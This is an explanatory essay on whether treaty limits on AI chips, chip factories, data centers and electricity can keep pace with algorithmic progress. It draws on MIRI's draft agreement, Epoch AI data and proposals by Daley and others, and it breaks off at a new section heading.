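# Can limits on chips, factories, data centers and power keep up with AI progress?

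## What does it mean for AI progress to outrun a limit?

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would restrain the most capable AI systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and noted that such agreements rely largely on controlling the specialised chips that do the computing and the buildings that house them.

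AI developers replace their models within months, and treaties move far more slowly. Scientists spent two decades working out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the equivalent work for AI could not take that long. A treaty that named particular models might be out of date before it came into force. A treaty might instead limit things that change more slowly, such as chips, the factories that make them, data centers and electricity supply. Whether that would work depends on how tightly these physical inputs constrain what models can do, which in turn depends on how developers make and use the models.

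### From chips to answers

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which set how strongly the parts of a neural network affect one another. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

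The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on selected examples, or rewards it for answers that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or a working program. This has usually used far less computation than pre-training. Running the finished model is called inference. A user asks something, and the chips compute an answer from the weights. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes more computation. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference, although larger pre-training runs still help.

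Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it, which is called inference, can take only a few (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). But inference adds up as a model is used more. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took as much computation as a trillion single inferences, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. A model with hundreds of millions of users can run so many inferences that together they use several orders of magnitude more computation than its training did.

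The unit for all of this is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. A chip's speed is a rate, FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. To get the training compute of a model, meaning the total FLOP spent on producing it, one multiplies four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × share of the peak achieved × running time

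*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a real case. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Training runs typically achieve 20 to 60 percent of peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40 percent, Meta's cluster would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Training the model required about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 70 days at that rate. Most leading models train for two to four months.

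Adding up a model's training compute is easy, but people disagree about what to include. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate data with another model, since a developer can reuse such data anywhere and nobody can reliably trace it. The same model can therefore have a higher total under one rule than under another.

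### Four things a treaty could limit

| Object of the limit | Usual unit | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number in existence, or made per year | Factories turn out more |
| Sites and power | Megawatts, or the peak FLOP/s of a cluster | Builders add halls and grid connections |
| A training run | FLOP | An operator uses more of its chips, or uses them for longer |
| Capability | Results on tests | Better methods, more training or longer running |

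Proposals usually combine several of these. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would cap chip production, seven would keep a register of where chips are, and four would require an authority's approval before training. Some also set a numerical threshold, either in FLOP for a training run or in FLOP/s for a cluster.

A training limit, which forbids runs above a stated number of FLOP, restricts what people do with hardware, though writers on the subject often treat it as a limit on the hardware itself. At the rate above, Meta's cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk, on its eighteenth day. After about six months it would pass 10^26 FLOP, the reporting level in a United States executive order that President Trump has since revoked. It would need no new chips or cables to get from the first level to the second.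 To extend the comparison with cars, a cap on chips is like a cap on the number of cars, while a training limit is like a ban on journeys above a certain length. Enforcing a training limit therefore requires somebody to measure how much computation each run uses.

A cap on chips still limits how much compute any single training run can use, through the multiplication above, but the limit is loose. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilization would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times what Llama 3.1 405B took to train.

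The main case for limiting something countable, such as the FLOP of a training run, is that capability is hard to limit directly. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before starting it, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Barnett adds that test results translate poorly into levels of risk. He also argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner has no proven way to show a rival state that every copy is gone. Countable quantities are only proxies for capability, though, which is what the parties fear.

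### Obeyed and overtaken

AI progress outruns a limit when every party obeys the limit and the capability that its authors wanted to prevent arrives all the same.

For a training limit, let L be the limit in FLOP, and let C(t) be the least training compute needed to produce the unwanted capability at time t. The limit works as long as C(t) is greater than L. Once C(t) falls to L or below, someone can lawfully train a model with that capability. L stays fixed unless negotiators change it, while C(t) falls as methods improve. Barnett cites published estimates of that fall ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

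*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two ways of looking at improvements in training efficiency, and both matter to a treaty. First, a given capability needs less training compute over time, which brings it within reach of smaller and poorer developers. Second, a given amount of training compute yields more capability over time, so the largest run the treaty allows produces a stronger model each year.

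*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, bases its limits on the algorithms of mid-2025 and leaves a margin for later progress. According to its notes, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP appear harmless so far, but further research could change this. Meta's cluster would finish a run of that size in under half an hour, which gives some idea of the intended margin.

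Whether a limit has been outrun also depends on its purpose, and the same 10^25 threshold can be too low for one purpose and too high for another. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds like the EU's to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day for closer scrutiny by regulators, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability over time. A regulator with that aim would raise the threshold as the biggest training runs grew. A treaty meant to keep one particular capability out of reach would have to lower it as methods improved.

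By this definition, AI progress cannot outrun a limit on capability itself, because the prohibited capability does not exist while everyone obeys the limit. Such a limit can still fail if somebody breaks it or if tests miss what a model can do.

### Hidden clusters, split runs and better methods

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, distinguishes outrunning a limit from cheating, since the two are easily confused. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed size and allow those runs to be monitored.

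He writes that a secret cluster is a detection problem. The training run breaks the agreement, but the other side may not notice. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size, at the same 40 percent utilization, could match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in about four months.

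Splitting one run among several firms or countries raises what Daley calls an accounting and attribution problem. Each share may be below the limit even though the total is above it. Inspectors might see every cluster and still not know that they were all working on the same model. If the treaty counts FLOP by firm, the split run may even be legal. Negotiators could close this gap by counting FLOP by model.

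Algorithmic efficiency is a different matter in Daley's scheme, because it changes how much capability a given amount of computation produces. Even when all computation is accurately accounted for, a run that complies with the limit can still produce what the limit was meant to prevent. In his test case, which requires declarations and forbids only undeclared runs, the other side would lose warning, because a model that should have alarmed it would come from a run too small to declare.

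Hidden violations and training runs that comply with the limit need different remedies. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They were arguing about how to detect violations, and more inspections would have given more assurance. Inspections don't help against a training run that breaks no rule. The parties would have to lower the limit, restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training, or control something else as well.

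In practice, the problems worsen one another. Barnett says a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that a developer can train below the limit is harmless. Better algorithms threaten both conditions because they let developers train more capable models within the limit and shrink the cluster that a cheat would have to hide. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden clusters to fail before other parts of enforcement.

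### Four routes past a limit

Progress can outrun a limit on inputs or on training by four routes.

- Better algorithms let a developer get from a permitted training run what once took a forbidden one.
- Longer running lets a model that met every training rule do harder things, because its operator spends more computation on each answer.
- Existing chips, made before a cap on production took effect, go on working, and their owners can move them into bigger clusters or switch them from serving users to training.
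- Existing models, whose weights developers already hold or have published, remain available for further training, for use inside new software, or as teachers whose outputs train other models.

These routes are more effective against some kinds of limit than others. Better algorithms weaken every limit measured in hardware or FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls better algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance.

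A limit on training compute doesn't restrict running a model for longer, because inference is not training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined three threshold regimes, in the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that none attached any duty to inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that tries many times or reasons at length. A limit set at 10^25 would stop the first model and permit the second. Ansari also calls it "empirically false" that training compute determines capability, which goes too far if it implies that training no longer matters, since Bengio and colleagues describe gains from larger pre-training. Running a model for longer still takes chips and electricity, so a cap on chips would limit it to some extent.

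A cap on new production doesn't cover existing chips, but a training limit does, provided that inspectors know where those chips are. Existing models are the hardest for a treaty to control. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a single portable drive.

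## How fast do models, chips, factories, data centers and power supplies change?

The argument for limiting physical inputs depends on those inputs changing more slowly than models do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score and records which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these leads were within the index's margin of error, so a stricter count would give somewhat longer leads. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the top two scores in mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had replaced them, according to its *Our latest work*.

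A new generation of chips arrives about every two years. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, its successor Blackwell in late 2024 and the next generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. Buyers switch quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell has largely replaced the H100 and H200, and that one later Blackwell chip, the B300, accounts for most of the computing capacity Nvidia sells.

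Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the fullest set of estimates for buildings and factories. Its lead times start when investors can credibly commit the money and end at a loosely defined point between first production and full capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures from the start of construction, which comes later. For grid power, the article *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives rough durations that include permits and connection studies.

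| What changes | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | About 7 weeks (longest lead 352 days) | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia chip generation | About 2 years | Nvidia's shipping dates |
| Delivery of a large chip order | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Large data center | 1–2 years (fastest 122 days) | Epoch AI |
| Data center of 1 gigawatt (GW) | 1–3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Large power plant for AI sites | 2–3 years (2–6 years for past US plants) | Epoch AI |
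| Solar, wind or battery project on the grid | About 5 years | *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* |
| New transmission line | About 10 years | *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |

### Slow to build, quick to multiply

The seven-week figure and the two- and four-year figures measure different things. Seven weeks is the time between model records, while two years is the time it takes to build one data center. Building a model also takes months. If we count records for both, data centers are not far behind. In data from Epoch AI, the largest computing capacity at a single site rose on eight occasions between August 2024 and May 2026, or about once every twelve weeks, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000.

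Epoch AI fits a growth rate of 3.3 times a year to those records. The fit uses only a few data points, which are themselves estimated, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. When the researchers varied the data at random within plausible errors, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Even at 2.3 times a year, the largest site would grow about twelvefold in three years.

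Some individual projects have also been very fast. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, where the company put some of its chips in tents, had no working AI capacity in September 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but held the record eight months later. The dates could be off by about three months either way, but "years to build" doesn't describe a site like this well.

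Worldwide growth is slower than growth at the record sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. If growth continued at 2.5 times a year, the capacity sold each quarter would be nearly 16 times larger after three years.

Capacity that takes years to build can still multiply within a treaty's term, because builders have many projects in progress at once and start more each year. Suppose that every data center takes three years to build and that each year builders start twice as much capacity as the year before. If a treaty then bans new construction but lets builders finish what they have begun, completions keep doubling for three more years, because those projects started before the ban. By the time construction stops, total capacity is eight times what it was when the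 parties signed.

Much data center capacity is already under construction. The five biggest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) would together have about 9.1 GW for their computing hardware when completed in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a ban on new projects would miss all five. Arnold (2026) reports in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* that more than 23 GW of data centers of all kinds are under construction worldwide. A treaty therefore has to say whether it stops builders from breaking ground, finishing a building or installing chips in it, and a limit takes effect sooner if it applies to a later stage.

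The capacity of the largest data centers also grows in jumps. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach about three times Colossus 2's capacity. Negotiators would be wrong to conclude from a flat year in 2026–27 that the build-out had levelled off.

The build-out may slow down anyway. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, because buyers first need new data centers, then power plants, then factories. Investors also want to see returns on one expansion before they pay for the next. If the mid-2025 trend continued, a single AI company might have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. The evidence for a slowdown since mid-2025 is weak. Epoch AI sees hints of one in chip sales, but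 they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin.

### The unit of a cap

Suppose a treaty froze the electricity available to AI data centers. The owners could still replace old chips with new ones that do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the leading chips had doubled about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 percent a year. If P is the power ceiling and e the computation per watt at the start, the computing rate that the ceiling permits after t years is

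P × e × 1.4^t

After five years, 1.4^5 is about 5.4. A fixed power ceiling would permit more than five times the original computation.

A 1 GW facility full of H100s would have about 400 megawatts for the chips themselves, because by the ratio that Epoch AI uses, a facility needs about 2.5 watts for every watt that goes to the chips. Cooling, networking and other equipment use the rest. At the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt and 40 percent utilization, the site could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about two days, compared with the roughly 70 days it took Meta. Five years later, with the same power and the newest chips, it would need about nine hours.

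The owner gets that gain only by buying new chips. If the same treaty also stopped chip production, efficiency would stay close to that of the last chips made. A power ceiling is therefore much tighter when combined with a cap on chips.

The record sites provide a rough check on the 40 percent figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is about 2.3 times a year. Record computing capacity grew 3.3 times a year over much the same period. Dividing computing growth by power growth shows that computation per watt grew about 1.4 times a year.

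A cap on the number of chips has the same weakness, because each chip keeps getting faster. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance per chip on 16-bit numbers, a standard format in AI, rose 36 percent a year. According to Epoch AI research described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, the rate is 60 percent for chips in leading supercomputers. After five years, the same number of chips would give 4.7 times the computation at the first rate and 10.5 times at the second. Computing capacity can outgrow the chip count within months. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65 percent, but Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of those shipments doubled because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips.

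Capping FLOP/s directly works better, provided the treaty fixes the number format. Chips usually do about twice as many operations a second when each number takes half as many bits, so an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the treaty left the format open, an owner could roughly double the permitted number of chips by counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones.

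Even a carefully defined FLOP/s cap does not limit how fast chips can move data in and out of memory and between one another, and running a model depends heavily on both. Epoch AI built an index that takes both into account. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Hardware with the same FLOP/s could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A treaty that counted only FLOP/s would have missed this increase, though one year is too short to establish a trend.

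### Which megawatts?

A data center's power has at least three common definitions: the power for the chips alone, for all computing hardware (IT power), or for the whole facility, including cooling. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of facility power at the end of 2025. At 2.5 watts of facility power per watt of chip power, only about 12 GW of that was for the chips.

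Whether a limit applies to IT power or facility power would decide which sites break it. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas at 824. Only New Carlisle would exceed a limit of 1 GW of IT power. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 or 1.4 unless it knows more about a site. By facility power, Colossus 2 would also exceed 1 GW, and Abilene would be just under or somewhat over it, depending on the multiplier.

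The site with the most power does not necessarily have the most computing capacity. That same month, Epoch AI named Colossus 2 the largest data center by computing capacity, although it was second by power.

A ceiling on each site would also let developers combine several sites. Researchers at Epoch AI have sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. They expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before trying this, but a treaty that banned those sites would give developers a reason to try it earlier.

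### Bottlenecks that a treaty could count

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, and several steps in making and running them could hold up the build-out.

Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are probably the easiest to count. They come largely from one company, ASML in the Netherlands, and a factory waits 12 to 18 months for delivery. Inspectors could check ASML's deliveries against the machines in each factory. But these machines also print chips for phones and ordinary computers. A cap tight enough to limit AI chips would also limit those chips, unless inspectors also monitored what each factory made.

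Memory and packaging are closer to the finished AI chip. Leading AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced packaging joins to the processor. Under a treaty, inspectors could count stacks and packaged chips as they leave the factory and check the two totals against each other, since each type of AI chip uses a known number of stacks. But memory makers also increase the capacity and speed of each stack, so a cap on the number of stacks would allow more computing power over time, as a cap on the number of chips does. It would be safer to count total memory capacity and data rate instead of stacks.

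People disagree about how far power limits data center construction. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, warned that permits and regulation could keep the United States from meeting the energy demand of large AI data centers. According to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, the backlog for gas turbines runs into the early 2030s, and the utility AEP Ohio paused new data center connections. But researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and construction since then supports their view. OpenAI's Abilene site grew from about 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 to about 0.8 GW in November.

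Developers have kept building partly by generating power on site instead of drawing it from the grid. Many install gas turbines, and some plan to connect to the grid later. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* attributes the use of on-site gas partly to how quickly such plants can be built. In the first half of 2026, developers of the largest proposed data centers still planned to generate all their own power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). A treaty would have to count power at the data center itself, because counting grid connections would miss these sites.

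Outsiders can estimate a large data center's power use from its cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. A site that appears to use 1 GW may well use anything from 0.7 to 1.4 GW, so these estimates can't prove a small violation. In September 2026, Epoch AI's data covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and works mostly from public and commercial sources, so treaty inspectors with access to records and buildings should do better.

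### Is it too late to limit factories?

A leading-edge factory that a company commits to in late 2026 would reach production around 2031. If decisive progress in AI comes before then, all the chips behind it will come from factories that already exist or are under construction, so a ban on new factories would make no difference. The same reasoning counts against subsidizing new factories to win a race that might be over within a few years.

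If AI progresses fast enough, limits on new factories would come too late, but a treaty could also limit what existing factories make. Buyers typically wait about half a year for a large order of chips, so a halt to shipments could slow new data centers within months. Stopping deliveries of lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because upgrading a factory takes about two years from order to full output. A treaty meant to affect the next three years would have to start with finished chips and nearly completed data centers.

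But nobody knows when decisive progress will come, which is a reason to include factories as well. If negotiators left them out in 2027 and changed their minds in 2030, the factories that companies started in the meantime would be about to open. The AI progress that a treaty was meant to slow could also shorten the lead times for factories, the slowest input to build. Epoch AI notes that robots might speed up construction and that AI systems might improve project designs, though it considers this very speculative.

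## Why limit physical inputs rather than models?

The case for a treaty on physical inputs depends partly on how long factories and power plants take to build, but also on four claims about how developers train AI models. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips, few companies can make those chips, and the sites that house them are too large to hide. The fourth claim is that inspectors can measure the computation before the model exists, whereas nobody knows what the model can do until afterwards. These claims describe the largest training runs well but smaller runs much less well, and the best-known draft treaties would forbid some fairly small ones.

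### Chips, suppliers, sites and FLOP

Inspectors can look for the large number of chips that training a strong model requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates that 16 H100 chips running nonstop at half their peak 8-bit rate would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, a thousand H100s would take about twelve days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training a strong model therefore takes hundreds or thousands of chips, which is more than any hobbyist owns but far fewer than the largest clusters contain.

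That number depends on current methods. Better algorithms reduce it every year, and today's leading models all come from one approach, training large neural networks. The drafters concede that another approach might need far less computation, and that their agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded.

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. According to the draft, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Most AI chips come from a family of manufacturing processes that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors at those plants could record each chip as it left and distinguish AI chips, which have large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, from phone chips. Taiwan's disputed status would make it awkward for Taiwan to join a treaty, so the draft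 suggests that it declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The supply chain may not stay so narrow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can get under an export license, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. A second supply chain would weaken a treaty less than a blockade, since a treaty that included China could put inspectors in Chinese factories. But a country that left the treaty would keep its factories. The MIRI draft therefore presumes approval for trade in AI chips between members, but requires both the United States and China to approve any sale of chipmaking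 machines.

Large data centers are hard to hide, and satellites can reliably find those with about 10,000 H100s or more. The drafters are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips can be found, and they expect real difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100.

Inspectors may also see a building without knowing what goes on inside. Daley borrows a comparison from the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to recognize and stays where it is, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley puts large AI clusters between the two. They are visible from satellites, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they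 are computing. That information would also show how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis.

The claim about timing is the strongest of the four. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why developers can't simply forecast what a model will be able to do. They can train a series of small models and measure each one's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows, so they can estimate a larger model's loss. But they can't tell from the loss whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The estimate also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

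The same ignorance is also a problem for a limit in FLOP. If nobody can predict what a run of 10^25 FLOP will produce, nobody can be sure that 10^24 is safe. MIRI accepts this and describes its own number as a gamble. Negotiators can enforce a FLOP limit in advance, but they still have to guess where to set it.

### From one number to a system of controls

Early proposals relied mostly on a single compute threshold. In October 2023, the policy paper *Taking control* recommended that governments prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the idea into treaty text.

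Miotti's treaty would ban anyone from developing, owning or using an AI system above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Governments would report where they had large concentrations of chips and practice stopping a training run before or just after it crossed the limit. Miotti expected these thresholds to become outdated, because dangerous systems will need less computation as algorithms improve, or even as users find better ways to prompt them. The treaty would therefore require the parties to review the limit at least once a year.

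Parts of this draft are out of date. Its definition of FLOP covers only 32-bit operations. Developers now commonly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the definition, read literally, would miss most of the computation in a modern training run. The ban on ownership is also unrealistic now, because by MIRI's count 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.

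*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, keeps Miotti's upper limit and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using older models, including those above the limit, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. To stop developers from exploiting number formats, inspectors would count either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher.

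Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, governments would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Inspectors would monitor new chips from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Inside the data centers, they would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

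The draft firmly limits training, not the amount of hardware. Chips matter because inspectors can use them to check compliance with that limit. Factories could keep making chips and builders could keep expanding data centers, as long as inspectors could track every chip. An executive council led by the United States and China could cap annual production, but would not have to.

The drafters considered the harsher alternative of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries much longer to respond. The drafters chose to leave the chips in place, even though a violator could then move quickly, because people would keep the benefits of existing AI and governments would be more likely to sign. They rely on monitoring, and on the will to act against violators, to make up for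 the shorter warning.

### Why the limit is below existing models

When MIRI published its limit of 10^24 FLOP, several models had already been trained with more. DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI was concerned that someone might build a superintelligence that humans cannot control, and it didn't consider these models dangerous in that sense. It gives several reasons for setting the limit so low anyway.

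One reason is that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake. It also thought the best models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities. Developers had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI thought it plausible that AI systems could do advanced AI research on their own within a couple of years.

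The other main reason is that a limit on models could become too loose before it takes effect. MIRI assumed that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP after one year would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 at the start, about the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. After two years it would match 9 × 10^24, well above either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. A limit that looked stricter than the state of the art in November 2025 would thus permit new models better than both by the time it took effect. MIRI added that more recent data suggested an even faster decline.

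Some past treaties set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up thousands of nuclear warheads. Those governments could destroy the excess, but governments have no comparable way to scrap a model whose weights are already on computers around the world, which is why MIRI's limit applies only to new training.

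A low limit is harder to enforce. The four claims in favor of controlling inputs work best for a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. At 10^24 FLOP, a violator would need about a million dollars' worth of computing time, or 1,000 H100s for twelve days, and MIRI is unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size from the outside. Its proposal therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100s to be declared, since 16 would take two years to reach the limit. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters that small. It accepted weaker enforcement because a higher limit would be more likely to permit something dangerous.

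### Why research restrictions came in

Even a low limit only buys some time if algorithms keep improving. The MIRI draft therefore prohibits research that advances general AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It says that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but treats it as necessary here because better algorithms would keep increasing AI capability even if computing power were limited.

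Suppose a dangerous capability requires slightly more than 10^24 FLOP when the agreement takes effect, so the limit just prevents it. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will reach about 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in about a week. Under the original rules, nobody would need permission for a run of that size or have to declare a cluster that small. Lowering the limits as the requirement falls would only postpone the problem, because governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

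Improvement can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation required by a factor of about 7.2, equal to around two years of average progress. Under a treaty, a similar jump could remove much of the safety margin before the parties had time to react.

The drafters think they can police research because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do it. Governments would use interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. Developers of approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar technique in their code would be evidence of banned research. But the list would not help with hidden runs, and a small group can discuss an idea without buying any chips. MIRI acknowledges that the research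 restrictions would become harder to verify if many people had access to AI systems that were capable researchers.

The research ban weakens the claim that a treaty can count chips and leave the rest of AI development alone. The people who have worked out an input-based agreement in most detail do not trust its hardware controls to last without restrictions on research. In November 2025, they believed the full set of measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that delay could make it inadequate.

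### Warning instead of prohibition

In Daley's test case, the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. This suits two countries that are not ready to stop, because neither has to give up a run. AI companies, cloud providers and cluster operators would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. If the records and inventories did not match, the secretariat could ask for access.

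Daley calls this "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" but thinks it is still worth having, because a surprise in AI could set off an expensive emergency effort to catch up. The bargain appeals to both sides only if each expects the other to continue and neither thinks a small lead will turn into lasting dominance. A country that expected such dominance would have good reason to keep its largest runs secret. The warning must also arrive early, because the other side can't prevent a run that monitors discover after the developer has trained the model and copied it.

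Setting the threshold wrong would usually do less harm under this scheme than under a ban. A ban with too low a threshold would deprive people of useful models, while too high a threshold could let somebody build a dangerous one. A declaration threshold that is too low mainly produces extra declarations. Negotiators could therefore start well below the level that worried them, to leave room for better algorithms. However, each extra declaration may reveal something about a company's methods or a country's reserves of computing power. Daley expects governments to resist for that reason, and expects opponents of an agreement to exploit whatever uncertainty remains when governments withhold information.

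Daley regards large training runs as a practical warning sign for the near term. He does not claim that training compute will always be the right thing to watch, since running a model for longer can add abilities without any new training run to declare. He wants the agreement to change what it monitors as the technology changes.

### The case for denial

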